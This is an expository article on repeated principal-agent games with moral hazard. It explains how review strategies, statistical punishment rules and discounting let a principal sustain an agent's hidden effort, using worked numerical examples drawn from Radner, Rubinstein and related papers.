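# Repeated principal-agent games with moral hazard: how imperfect monitoring and the threat of punishment sustain effort

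## The hidden-effort problem and its repetition

In a repeated principal-agent game with moral hazard, a principal pays an agent to act on her behalf but cannot see his effort. She sees only the result, which depends on luck as well as effort. The two face the same situation again each period, with no foreseeable end. Economists use this model to work out how far the prospect of future dealings can replace direct supervision.

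Owners and managers fit the description, as do clients and lawyers, landlords and tenants, and regulators and public utilities. The phrase "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Radner (1989) explains in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory* that the policyholder is the agent, who decides how much care to take while the insurer sees only whether an accident happened, and that full cover gives him less reason to be careful. Economists now use the phrase whenever the principal cannot see the agent's action and the agent would prefer a different action from the one the principal wants.

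Both parts of that definition matter. Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016), in *Contract theory*, point out that if the agent shared the principal's interests, she could pay him a fixed salary without needing to watch him. If she could watch him, she could pay the fixed salary on condition that he worked. She has to base his pay on results, as a proxy for effort, only when their interests conflict and she can't observe his effort.

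Economists first studied the single encounter. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) credits James Mirrlees with the first general treatment, in the mid-1970s, of how to motivate an agent who provides a service. Holmström (1979) remarks at the end of *Moral hazard and observability* that when the same situation recurs, luck tends to even out and bad behaviour shows up more clearly, so moral hazard should become less of a problem. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, turned this idea into a theorem for relationships of a fixed, sufficiently long duration, but only with approximate equilibria, in which a player might still gain a very small amount by cheating. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied endless relationships between impatient people, using about the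 smallest model in which the whole problem appears.

### The one-period game

In that model the agent's work ends either in success, worth 1 to the principal (say, a million dollars), or in failure, worth 0. The principal first announces a wage w₁ for success and a wage w₀ for failure, neither of them negative. The agent then chooses his effort, a, which Radner measures as the probability of success. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the wage she announced for it. Only the agent ever learns a. The principal has imperfect monitoring because she sees only the outcome, which is a random signal of his effort.

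The principal's payoff is the result minus the wage. The agent's is the utility P(w) that he draws from his wage, minus the cost Q(a) of his effort. On average they get

u = a(1 − w₁) − (1 − a)w₀ for the principal, and

v = aP(w₁) + (1 − a)P(w₀) − Q(a) for the agent.

P rises with the wage, but by less and less, so the agent is risk-averse. Suppose P(w) = √w. A sure wage of 0.25 is then worth 0.5 to him, while an even chance of 0.5 or nothing, which pays the same on average, is worth only 0.354. Q rises faster and faster with effort, so each extra bit of effort is harder on him than the last. The principal is risk-neutral, so she cares only about her average takings. This is a simplification, but employers are usually better placed to bear risk than their employees.

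The principal's strategy in this game is a scheme, and the agent's is a rule that assigns an effort to every scheme she might announce. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only his or her own. Radner also requires the agent's effort to be his best reply to every possible scheme, including the ones the principal does not choose. This slightly stronger condition, which game theorists call perfection, rules out bluffs such as a threat to do no work unless the bonus is enormous. The principal can therefore predict what effort each scheme will produce, and she picks the one that leaves her best off. The result is the one-period equilibrium, with payoffs (u\*, v\*).

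Equivalently, the principal chooses a scheme and an effort together, subject to an incentive constraint that the agent do at least as well by taking the intended action as by taking any other. Holmström adds a participation constraint that the agent do at least as well as he could elsewhere. Radner omits this constraint and relies on the wage floor, which exists because an agent has only so much money to lose. He writes that including both would complicate the exposition without essentially changing the results.

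### Why a single encounter wastes value

An arrangement is Pareto efficient if no other arrangement makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The one-period equilibrium is not Pareto efficient.

If the principal replaces any scheme that pays differently for success and failure with a fixed wage equal to its average, and effort stays the same, she loses nothing, because she cares only about the average. The agent gains, because he no longer bears any risk. So every efficient arrangement pays a fixed wage. But an agent on a fixed wage gets nothing for succeeding, and he dislikes effort, so he chooses a = 0. Any scheme that gets him to work must tie his pay to his results, which puts risk on the only player who is averse to it.

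Effort is efficient when P′(w) = Q′(a). If an agent on a fixed wage w works slightly harder, raising the chance of success by a small amount h, the principal gains h and the agent's disutility of effort rises by Q′(a)h. A raise of Q′(a)h/P′(w) would offset this. As long as that raise is less than h, both can gain from the extra effort. The gains run out when the raise equals h, which gives the condition above. Many combinations of w and a satisfy it, some better for the principal and others better for the agent.

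Holmström lists three exceptions. If luck plays no part, the principal can infer the agent's effort from the result. If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can in effect sell him the enterprise for a fixed fee and let him keep whatever it earns. The agent then bears all the risk, to which he is indifferent. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that the principal would gain nothing from observing such an agent's effort. Radner notes that the agent must have enough money to pay the fee in a bad period. The sale is therefore impossible if wages cannot be negative.

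The remaining exception, which is more relevant to what comes later, arises when some results prove that the agent slacked. Suppose the result equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Any result below the agreed effort is then proof of slacking, so the principal can threaten to punish such results severely without any risk to a diligent agent. When the only results are success and failure, however, and a lies strictly between 0 and 1, a diligent agent sometimes fails and a lazy one sometimes succeeds, so neither result proves whether the agent slacked.

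Results still give some evidence of effort. Holmström shows that, when the agent chooses between high and low effort, pay under the best one-period scheme depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. The agent earns a bonus when the ratio exceeds 1 and takes a penalty when it is below 1. The scheme pays him as if the principal were inferring his effort from the result, even though she already knows what effort the scheme will produce. Pay must still depend on the result, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to make the effort she expects.

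### A worked example

Let P(w) = √w and Q(a) = a²/2. If the agent earns w₀ for failure and w₁ for success, his best choice of effort is a = √w₁ − √w₀. Paying for failure never helps the principal, because it costs her money and weakens his incentive to succeed. She therefore sets w₀ = 0, he chooses a = √w₁, and her average payoff is √w₁(1 − w₁), which is largest at w₁ = 1/3. The agent's effort is then a ≈ 0.577, the principal gets u\* ≈ 0.385 and the agent gets v\* ≈ 0.167.

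The principal pays about 0.192 per period on average, but because the pay is risky, the agent values it only as much as a guaranteed 0.111, so 0.081 of value is lost. Effort is also too low. The principal could increase it by raising the bonus, but to reach a = 5/6, for instance, she would have to pay 0.694 for each success, and her payoff would drop to 0.255.

A fixed wage of 0.36 and an effort of 5/6 satisfy the efficiency condition, since P′(0.36) and Q′(5/6) both equal 5/6. The principal gets û = 5/6 − 0.36 ≈ 0.473 and the agent gets v̂ = 0.6 − 0.347 ≈ 0.253. Both are better off than in the one-period equilibrium. An efficient combination of wage and effort with this property is called a target pair, and its payoffs are written (û, v̂). Any fixed wage between roughly 0.32 and 0.40, combined with the corresponding efficient effort, is also a target pair.

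| Arrangement | Wage | Effort | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-period equilibrium | 0 for failure, 1/3 for success | 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.167 |
| Target pair | 0.36 in either case | 0.833 | 0.473 | 0.253 |
| Fixed wage, idle agent | 0.36 in either case | 0 | −0.36 | 0.6 |

The last row shows the difficulty: an agent who takes the fixed wage of 0.36 and does nothing gets a payoff of 0.6, more than twice what he gets by working as agreed. In a single encounter nothing stops him from shirking, so the principal never offers the fixed wage. In a repeated game, the incentive to work has to outweigh the 0.347 he would gain each period by shirking.

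### Playing the game again and again

In the repeated game, the principal and agent play the one-period game infinitely many times, with independent luck each time. The principal remembers the schemes she announced and the successes and failures that followed. The agent remembers all of this and his own past efforts, and he hears the current scheme before choosing how hard to work. A strategy tells a player what to do in every period after every history the player might have observed.

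People usually care less about later payoffs than about earlier ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff five periods away counts for 0.59 of what it would count for today. A patient player has a δ near 1. Radner lets the two players differ in patience, but a single δ for both keeps the arithmetic simple. If the agent expects v₁ in the first period, v₂ in the second and so on, his normalised payoff is

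v = (1 − δ)(v₁ + δv₂ + δ²v₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the total on the scale of a single period. Someone who gets 0.253 in every period has a normalised payoff of 0.253 for any δ, so payoffs from long relationships are directly comparable with the numbers in the table.

In one equilibrium of the repeated game, the principal offers the one-period scheme in every period regardless of history, and the agent always gives his one-period reply. Neither can do better given what the other does, and the payoffs are (u\*, v\*) at any discount factor. Repetition therefore does not guarantee an improvement, but it lets the players agree to something better under the threat of returning to this equilibrium if the agreement breaks down.

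As a benchmark, suppose the principal could observe effort at the end of each period but could respond only by changing later terms. She pays 0.36 as long as the agent has always worked at 5/6, and after any lapse the two return permanently to the one-period equilibrium. An agent who idles once gets 0.6 now and 0.167 in every later period, for a normalised payoff of (1 − δ)0.6 + δ(0.167). Steady work gives him 0.253, which is at least as much when δ is about 0.80 or higher. The principal has no reason to break the agreement by announcing a different scheme. The agent would hear it before working and respond in his short-term interest, so she could get at most 0.385, less than the 0.473 she already gets.

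This plan fails when effort is hidden, because an agent who works exactly as agreed still fails in one period out of six. If a single failure ended cooperation for good, cooperation would last six periods on average and end without anyone having cheated. If failures had no consequences, the agent would idle. The principal therefore needs to see more than one result before judging the agent, but waiting delays any punishment, and Radner observes that a later punishment deters less the more heavily the agent discounts the future. In his solution, the review strategy, the principal pays a fixed wage for a set number of periods and then judges the agent on the total number of successes.

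Radner points out that judging by totals also reduces the agent's risk without removing his reason to work, because good and bad luck partly cancel when pay depends on many results together. A rich agent, or one who could borrow freely, might get the same protection by saving in good periods and drawing on his savings in bad ones. But Radner has in mind managers whose results vary by far more than they own or could borrow, so the relationship itself has to provide the insurance.

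### With and without binding promises

Holmström (1999) interprets the early results of Radner and Ariel Rubinstein as showing that explicit long-term contracts can reduce the cost of incentives to zero when nobody discounts the future. Radner stresses that his own review strategies need no binding contract. The classic papers answer two different questions that are easy to confuse.

Radner asks which outcomes can be equilibria when neither player can make binding long-term commitments. In his game the principal must honour the scheme she has announced for the current period, but she cannot bind herself for the next one. Any agreement must therefore be self-enforcing, so that she too prefers to continue at every point. The agent threatens to return to short-term behaviour if she departs from the agreed wage. When the players are patient there are many such equilibria, with payoffs ranging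 from the low (u\*, v\*) to values close to a target pair. Radner constructs good equilibria but does not try to find the best one available at a given δ. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) studies the whole set of equilibrium payoffs for a general class of games in which players see only noisy signals of one another's actions.

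William Rogerson (1985) and Spear and Srivastava, in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (1987), instead assume that the principal can commit, or bind herself in advance, to a plan covering more than the current period, and they look for the plan that is best for her. Only the agent's temptations then matter. He cannot commit to a level of effort, because nobody could check whether he had kept his word. The result is an optimal contract, whereas Radner's question leads to a set of possible outcomes. Spear and Srivastava describe the contract using the agent's promised utility, which is the expected discounted utility he is owed from the next period on.

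When the players are very patient, being able to make binding promises adds little to efficiency. Radner notes that a principal who could commit would choose something better than a review strategy, but his review strategies already come close to full efficiency as δ approaches 1. Commitment may help the principal more at a lower δ, though Malcomson and Spinnewyn found in *The Multiperiod Principal-Agent Problem* (1988) that efficient contracting under moral hazard alone requires no long-term commitment from her.

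Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compare a principal who has commitment power and privately sees the signals of performance with players who rely on public signals. The first arrangement can achieve more. But as the players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks in proportion to the same power of 1 − δ in both cases, under a condition on how well the signals distinguish one deviation from another.

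## Statistical punishment when the future counts as much as the present

The principal needs a long record to judge the agent's effort, because she can infer almost nothing from a single failure. Over 1,000 periods, an agent who works at the agreed effort of 5/6 fails about 167 times, give or take 12. An agent who lets his effort slip to 3/4 fails about 250 times, and bad luck almost never produces a gap that large.

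The earliest results assume that the players do not discount the future at all, so the time it takes to collect such a record does not matter. Each player cares only about the long-run average payoff, the limit of (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T)/T as the number of periods T grows. Radner points out that whenever a stream of payoffs has such a limit, its normalised discounted value approaches the same number as the discount factor δ approaches 1. The long-run average is therefore a natural way to model a perfectly patient player. However, it also means that events in any finite number of periods have no effect on anyone's payoff.

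### Offences that may be accidents

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, applied this criterion to a legal problem. A taxpayer has left some income off his return. The authorities can see the omission but can't tell whether he forgot the income or hid it. Punishing every omission would hurt honest people, but if the authorities forgive every omission, everyone will cheat.

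In the model, an individual chooses each period whether to commit an offence deliberately. If he refrains, he still commits it by accident with probability α. Society, as the principal, sees every offence but can't tell whether it was deliberate, and chooses whether to punish. Rubinstein chose the payoffs below to make the exposition easier.

| Outcome | Society | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| No offence | 4 | 3 |
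| Accident, no punishment | 3 | 4 |
| Accident, punishment | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberate offence, no punishment | 2 | 4 |
| Deliberate offence, punishment | between 1 and 3 | 2 |

Rasmusen (2001), in reading notes on the paper, remarks that the individual gains as much from an accidental offence as from a deliberate one. That is true of underpaid tax, where the taxpayer keeps the money either way, but not when a court convicts someone of an act that never happened.

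Suppose α = 0.1 and the game occurs once. If society announces that it will punish every offence, the individual gets 2.8 on average by refraining and 2 by offending, so he refrains and society gets 3.7. If it announces leniency, he offends and society gets 2. Society therefore chooses to punish, and one honest person in ten is punished for an accident. Both sides would prefer leniency and honesty, which would give society 3.9 and the individual 3.1, but an individual who expects leniency can get 4 by offending.

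In the repeated game society can achieve this better outcome by consulting the individual's record. In period t + 1 it punishes an offence only if offences have occurred in more than a share α + α_t of the first t periods, where

α_t = √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t), with k greater than 1.

The individual may exceed the expected number of accidents, αt, by up to tα_t. This allowance grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of periods, so the tolerated rate of offences falls towards α. With α = 0.1 and k = 1.1, the rule works out as follows.

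| Periods so far | Expected accidents | Allowance | Tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 15.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 66 | 10.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 721 | 10.1% |

By the law of large numbers, an innocent person's rate of offences converges to α. This would be enough to protect him if the margin were fixed, but Rubinstein's margin shrinks, so the proof also depends on how quickly the rate converges. The law of the iterated logarithm gives the speed. With probability 1, the excess of accidents over αt comes close to √(2α(1 − α)t ln ln t) infinitely often, but it exceeds any fixed multiple of that amount greater than 1 only finitely many times. Because k is greater than 1, the allowance is such a multiple. An innocent person may therefore be punished, but the punishments eventually stop and don't affect his long-run average.

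A persistent offender can stay ahead of an honest person for a while, but not by any fixed amount for ever. An unpunished offence gives him 4 and every other outcome gives him 3 or less, so his average payoff can exceed 3 by no more than his rate of offences. If his average rises above 3 + α + α_t, his rate of offences must be above α + α_t, and society will punish his next offence. While his average stays above this threshold, he can get at most 3 per period, which lowers his average by at least α/(t + 1) each time. These reductions would add up without limit, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, so his average must eventually come back down to the threshold. The threshold falls towards 3 + α, the honest person's average payoff.

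If society tolerated a fixed excess ε instead of Rubinstein's shrinking margin, the individual could add deliberate offences at a rate of ε/2 and be punished only finitely often. With no margin, or with k below 1, society would keep punishing an innocent person forever. Any margin that shrinks to zero more slowly than Rubinstein's also works. The rule can be adapted to offences that society discovers only some of the time by building the probability of discovery into the threshold.

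### Insurance premiums that depend on past claims

In Rubinstein's model, a deliberate offence is always visible, but a lazy agent may succeed by luck and a careless driver may have no accident. *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard* (Rubinstein and Yaari, 1983) extended the idea to this harder case, in which the principal never observes the wrongdoing.

The owner of an asset worth 1 chooses how much to spend on care, which reduces the expected damage. An insurer offers to cover all damage for a premium. Suppose spending 0.05 on care cuts expected damage from 0.30 to 0.10. If they contract only once, an owner with full cover takes no care, so the insurer must charge at least 0.30, and the owner may prefer to go without insurance. If the insurer could rely on him to take care, a premium of 0.10 would cover her costs, and he would pay 0.15 for the premium and care together.

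In Rubinstein and Yaari's model, the insurer charges a low premium as long as the client's average claim exceeds the expected damage under proper care by no more than a set margin, and a high premium otherwise. The margin is √(2λσ² ln ln t / t), where σ² is the variance of damage under proper care, t is the number of insured periods so far, and λ is greater than 1. This is the same allowance as before, adapted to claims of varying size. The high premium must leave the client worse off than he would be with no insurance. Periods without cover do not enter the record, so he can return to the low premium only by buying cover at the high one until his average claim falls back within the margin.

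Although the insurer cannot see carelessness, the owner gains nothing in the long run by mixing careful and careless periods, whatever the pattern. He is risk-averse, and each extra unit of care reduces expected damage by less than the one before, so at the low premium any lasting rise in his average utility requires a definite rise in his average expected damage. By the law of large numbers, his claims eventually reflect that rise. By then the margin has shrunk, so the insurer charges the high premium and his average utility falls back.

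With this rule the insurer can obtain any combination of premium and care that leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without each other. Rubinstein and Yaari also prove that no other strategy can achieve more. A monopolist insurer can take nearly all the gain from the owner's extra care, while a public agency that only needs to break even leaves that gain to the owner. Neither outcome requires the enormous penalties that Mirrlees had used to bring a single contract close to efficiency.

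The insurer in this model announces her rule at the start and must keep to it. Rubinstein and Yaari remark that, with minor changes, their theorems become a version of the folk theorem, the general result that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what they could secure alone. Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, allowed the agent to run several projects at once and found that the players could sustain virtually all such payoffs with a simple rule that compares a weighted sum of past outcomes with a single threshold.

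### A long relationship with a known end

Real relationships end, and a known final date can prevent cooperation from starting. This happens if the one-period game has only one equilibrium and the players believe only credible threats. In the last period the agent has no future payoffs to lose, so he won't work for a fixed wage, and the principal offers the one-period scheme. Both players foresee this in the period before, and since nothing they do then can change it, they play the one-period equilibrium in that period too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

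The same unravelling occurs in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, explore one way to prevent this, in which the experience of cooperating makes defection less and less attractive, so that the players still cooperate near the end.

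Radner took a different approach in 1981 by relaxing the definition of equilibrium. A pair of strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, if neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has ε = 0. In Radner's theorem, each player's payoff is the average over all T periods. For any target pair and any positive ε, however small, every sufficiently long game has an ε-equilibrium that gives the principal at least û − ε and the agent at least v̂ − ε. He had already used the idea in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), where firms that are content to come close to their best responses can sustain a cartel.

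The principal in the 1981 paper follows a trigger strategy. She pays the agreed wage as long as the agent's record remains plausible. If it ever becomes implausible, both players revert to the one-period equilibrium for the rest of the game. Rubinstein and Yaari object that this is harsher than what is usually seen in practice. In their own model, the insurer forgives a client whose record recovers.

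A simple version of the trigger strategy shows why T must be large. Suppose the principal pays the fixed wage of 0.36 for T = 10,000 periods, but stops cooperating if the agent's successes fall more than 112 below the number expected at an effort of 5/6. That allowance is three times the standard deviation of the final total. A diligent agent has roughly a 0.3% chance of ever exceeding it, so both players get almost exactly their target payoffs. A lazy agent saves at most 5/6 of a unit of utility for each expected success he gives up. On average he can give up no more than about 113 successes before the principal stops cooperating, and he gains nothing from the punishment that follows. His total gain is therefore at most about 94, or 0.0094 per period. The principal has no reason to deviate, just as in the benchmark with visible effort.

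At T = 10,000, working as agreed is within 0.01 of the best the agent can do. At T = 100, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.10, which is more than the 0.086 he would gain from cooperation. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten requires a relationship a hundred times as long, because the allowance grows with the square root of T.

### What "approximate" concedes

As T rises, the average gain from cheating falls but the total gain grows. Over 10,000 periods, an agent with a typical record could idle through roughly the last 134 and stay within the allowance, gaining about 46 units of utility in total. Over a million periods, he could idle through the last 1,340. Radner's agent forgoes these gains because they are small when averaged over the whole relationship.

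Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, distinguish between measuring such a gain ex ante, from the start of the game, and contemporaneously, from the moment when the player deviates. Their example is a discounted prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other loses 1. Suppose that two patient players cooperate until someone defects. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last period, which gains 1. If that period is N periods away, the gain is worth δᴺ at the start, which is less than any given ε in a long enough game. When the last period arrives, however, the gain is still 1. By the contemporaneous measure, perpetual defection is therefore the only approximate equilibrium for any ε below 1.

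The choice of measure affects how one can defend the approximation. One defence is that economists never know payoffs exactly, so a strategy that is nearly optimal in the model could be fully optimal in reality. Mailath and colleagues show that this defence works for pure strategies that pass the contemporaneous test, because each such equilibrium is an exact equilibrium of some game with almost the same payoffs. Strategies that pass only the ex ante test may have no such counterpart. They also note that Radner, in his work on cartels, considered an intermediate measure in which a player averages over only the remaining periods. Under that measure, cooperation remains nearly optimal until close to the end, but not at the end itself. It is easier to believe that an agent would not bother to calculate the best moment to start coasting than that he would work hard on his last day, when he could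 gain 0.347 by doing nothing.

### How long detection takes

The infinite games have no last day, and their equilibria are exact. Their weakness is that long-run average payoffs ignore how long detection takes. Suppose that each period in Rubinstein's model is a tax year, with α = 0.1 and k = 1.1. A taxpayer who deliberately hides income in one year out of ten raises his offence rate to 19% and can expect to cross the threshold after about 30 years. If he hides income in one year out of a hundred, his rate rises only to 10.9%, and he typically crosses it for good after more than 5,000 years. Under the theorem, both cases count as successful detection. The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose between rules, because a margin that shrinks far more slowly gives exactly the same long-run payoffs, even though it takes far longer to expose a cheat. Honest taxpayers get no guarantee about timing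 either. After 100 years, about 4% of them would be over the threshold through bad luck.

Full efficiency also requires that the players not discount the future. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, explains why a risk-averse agent and a principal who discount the future can approach efficiency but never reach it. If the agent's current wage is fixed, he works today only if success brings him better prospects than failure does. His future payoffs must therefore vary with luck, and because he is risk-averse, that variation causes some loss of efficiency. The loss disappears only when a single period has no weight in the players' total payoffs.

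As an alternative to the long-run average, *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain in equilibrium at every discount factor above some level. Its folk theorem extends to games in which only one side's actions are hidden, such as principal-agent games, if the signals are informative enough and the players also observe a public random draw.

The older rules fail this test because they tolerate too many offences as the record grows. After 10,000 periods under Rubinstein's rule, someone with a typical record could commit about 70 deliberate offences in a row before facing any punishment. At δ = 0.9, a penalty 70 periods away has less than a thousandth of the weight of one today. Radner concluded in 1985 that strategies from the papers without discounting do not appear to carry over to players who discount, and he replaced the lifelong record with periodic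 reviews, each of which starts a new record.

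## Periodic reviews when the future is discounted

At the end of each review period, the principal counts the agent's successes during that period. If the agent has met his quota, the fixed wage continues and a new review period begins. If not, both players return to the one-period equilibrium for a while before starting a new review period. Radner compares the method to a quality control chart, on which a factory records a machine's output and intervenes only when the readings deviate more than chance would explain.

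### The rules

A review lasts R periods, over which an agent who works at the target effort â expects Râ successes. The principal allows a margin B for bad luck, so the agent's quota is q = Râ − B. If he misses it, a penalty phase of M periods follows, in which she offers the one-period scheme and he gives his one-period reply.

The principal can also break the agreement, by announcing a different scheme during a review. For the rest of that review and the next M′ periods, the agent then chooses the action that maximizes his current-period payoff, and the principal can do no better than offer the one-period scheme.

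In the running example, the wage is 0.36 and the target effort is 5/6. The following numbers give a workable review strategy for very patient players.

| Quantity | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a review | R | 900 periods |
| Expected successes at the target effort | Râ | 750 |
| Margin of error | B | 40 |
| Quota | q | 710 |
| Penalty phase after a failed review | M | 9,000 periods |
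| Further penalty if the principal breaks the agreement | M′ | 24,300 periods |

The penalties look absurdly long beside the review. The reasons for their length come out of the proof.

### What a review strategy pays

Each new review puts both players back where they began, because the old record no longer counts. The agent's payoff from that point on is therefore the same v as at the very start, and one review with its possible penalty phase is enough to calculate it. Let φ be the probability that he fails the review, and let G be his normalised payoff during the review itself, (1 − δ)(v₁ + δv₂ + … + δᴿ⁻¹v_R). Then

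v = G + (1 − φ)δᴿv + φ[δᴿ(1 − δᴹ)v\* + δᴿ⁺ᴹv].

If he passes, a new review begins R periods after the old one did. If he fails, he gets v\* for M periods and the new review begins after R + M. Solving for v gives

v = [G + φδᴿ(1 − δᴹ)v\*] / [1 − δᴿ + φδᴿ(1 − δᴹ)].

The principal's payoff has the same form, with u in place of v.

Suppose the agent works at the target effort throughout, which Radner calls the good faith strategy. G is then (1 − δᴿ)v̂, and v is a weighted average of v̂ and v\*. As δ approaches 1, the weights become proportional to R and φM, the average numbers of periods he spends under review and under penalty. His payoff is close to v̂ if φM is small compared with R.

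### Why an honest agent seldom fails

An honest agent succeeds with probability 5/6 in each period, so his number of successes over 900 periods has a standard deviation of √(900 × 5/6 × 1/6), or about 11.2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random quantity lands k or more standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k². A margin of 40 is about 3.6 standard deviations, so the agent's chance of failing a review is at most 7.8%.

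Because the inequality holds for every distribution, it gives a crude bound. The actual chance here is about 0.02%. At that rate, an honest agent spends about two periods under penalty for every review, and a very patient one gets a payoff of almost exactly 0.253. At 7.8%, he would spend about 700 periods under penalty, and his payoff would drop to 0.215. The crude bound is enough for Radner because he lets R grow.

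He sets the margin at B = βR^ρ, with β > 0 and 1/2 < ρ < 1. The standard deviation grows like the square root of R, so because ρ is above 1/2, the margin outgrows it and Chebyshev's bound falls to zero as R grows. The margin also shrinks as a share of the quota because ρ is below 1, which leaves the agent less and less room to slack before he is likely to fail.

### Why a selfish agent seldom fails either

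The agent can use a cleverer strategy than working in good faith. Finding his best strategy requires solving for his effort at every possible count of successes in every period of the review. Radner avoids this calculation by comparing an upper bound on what any strategy can earn with the lower bound that good faith provides.

The agent gains at most a constant K from slacking for each expected success he gives up. In the example K is 5/6, his marginal cost of effort at the target. His successes fall short of Râ by at most B if he passes the review and by at most Râ if he fails. His expected shortfall is therefore at most φRâ + (1 − φ)B, and his gain from slacking during a review is at most K times that.

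Putting this gain into the payoff formula and letting δ approach 1, his payoff can exceed v̂ by at most

{(1 − φ)KB − φ[M(v̂ − v\*) − KRâ]} / (R + φM).

The term in square brackets is what a failed review costs him, less the most that he could have gained by earning it. Radner makes M proportional to R, with a multiple large enough to keep this term positive. Every failure then lowers the ceiling. But the agent will not settle for less than good faith would give him, which is nearly v̂, so he can't let φ rise far. The most he can profitably allow is about

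φ = KB / [M(v̂ − v\*) − KRâ + KB],

and this goes to zero as R grows, because B grows more slowly than R and M.

In the example, the bracketed term is positive when M exceeds about 8.1R, so the table uses M = 10R. The next table also uses M = 10R, with ρ = 3/4. Its last column treats an honest agent's failures as negligible.

| R | B | B as a share of R | Chebyshev bound for an honest agent | Ceiling on φ for a selfish agent |
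|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 7.8% | 18% |
| 9,000 | 225 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 90,000 | 1,265 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7% |

These ceilings fall slowly, and they are far above what an agent would choose. A very patient agent who had to pick one level of effort for all 900 periods would lower it only from 0.833 to about 0.82, and he would fail about 0.4% of his reviews. The principal would get about 0.46, close to her target of 0.473 and well above the 0.385 she gets in the one-period equilibrium.

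The principal's payoff follows from the same count of successes. Each missing success lowers her payoff by 1, so over a review she falls short of her target by at most φRâ + (1 − φ)B. When φ is small and B is small relative to R, she also comes close to her target.

### Why the principal keeps paying

The principal may still be tempted to end a review early. Suppose the agent reaches his 710th success with 48 periods to go and stops working. If she keeps to the agreement, she pays 0.36 in each of those periods and gets nothing, whereas the one-period scheme would earn her 0.385. Breaking the agreement gains her about 0.745 a period, or 36 in all.

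M′ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh this gain. An agent who passes his reviews with exactly 710 successes gives the principal about 0.429 a period, so each further period of penalty lowers her payoff by at least 0.044. If she is very patient, 813 such periods are enough to deter her from seeking the gain.

Radner's own condition covers the worst that could happen to her. He supposes that she pays for a whole review without one success and then has to sit through the agent's penalty phase as well. For a very patient principal it comes to

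(M′ − M)(u − u\*) > R(ŵ + u\*),

where ŵ is the agreed wage and u her payoff from the review strategy. In the example M′ must exceed M by about 17R, hence the 24,300 periods in the first table. This costs neither player anything, because she never breaks the agreement and the penalty never happens.

### The two theorems

Radner's Theorem 7.1 gives conditions under which a particular pair of review strategies is an equilibrium. The agent's strategy is a best reply by construction, so only the principal's side needs checking. The main condition is

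φâ + (1 − φ)B/R < û − u\*.

The left side is the most she can expect to lose per review period through missing successes, and the right side is her gain from cooperation. If the condition holds, the strategies are an equilibrium whenever she is patient enough and M′ is long enough.

The ceilings in the table above guarantee this condition only at R = 90,000. A harsher penalty can also ensure it. With R = 900 and M = 50R, a very patient agent can't profitably fail more than about 1% of his reviews, which comfortably meets the condition.

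The paper is known for Theorem 7.2. For any target pair and any sufficiently small positive ε, there is a review length R such that the review strategies are an equilibrium if both players are patient enough and M′ is long enough. In this equilibrium, the principal gets at least û − ε, the agent gets at least v̂ − ε, and the agent fails a review with probability at most ε. Both players therefore do strictly better than in the one-period equilibrium when their patience is above some critical level.

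Unlike the ε in Radner's 1981 theorem, this ε measures only how far the players fall short of the target, and no player can gain by cheating.

The order of the steps also matters. Radner first chooses a review period long enough to distinguish work from idleness, and only then asks how patient the players must be to care about a result that far off.

### How much patience a review needs

In the running example, an agent who takes the wage of 0.36 and never works gets 0.6 in each period of the review, is certain to fail, and then gets 0.167 in each period of the penalty phase. If he is very patient, only his average payoff matters. When M exceeds about 4R, or some 3,600 periods, that average falls below the 0.253 he could get by working.

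(The proof asks for 8.1R because it values every bit of effort that he saves at the marginal cost of the last and hardest bit. For an agent who does no work at all, that doubles the true saving.)

If the agent is less patient, even a permanent penalty may not deter him from idling. With a permanent penalty, the idle agent gets (1 − δᴿ)0.6 + δᴿ(0.167), which is less than 0.253 only if δᴿ is above about 0.80. With R = 900, δ must be above about 0.99975. If a period is a day, the review takes two and a half years, and the agent must value a payoff a year away at no less than about 91% of one today. That is believable, but if a period is a month, the review takes 75 years.

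When the principal could see effort after each period, cooperation in this example needed a δ of about 0.80. With a review every R periods, cooperation needs a δᴿ of about 0.80, because the review turns R periods into one long period. An agent who idles throughout collects R periods of gains before he can be punished.

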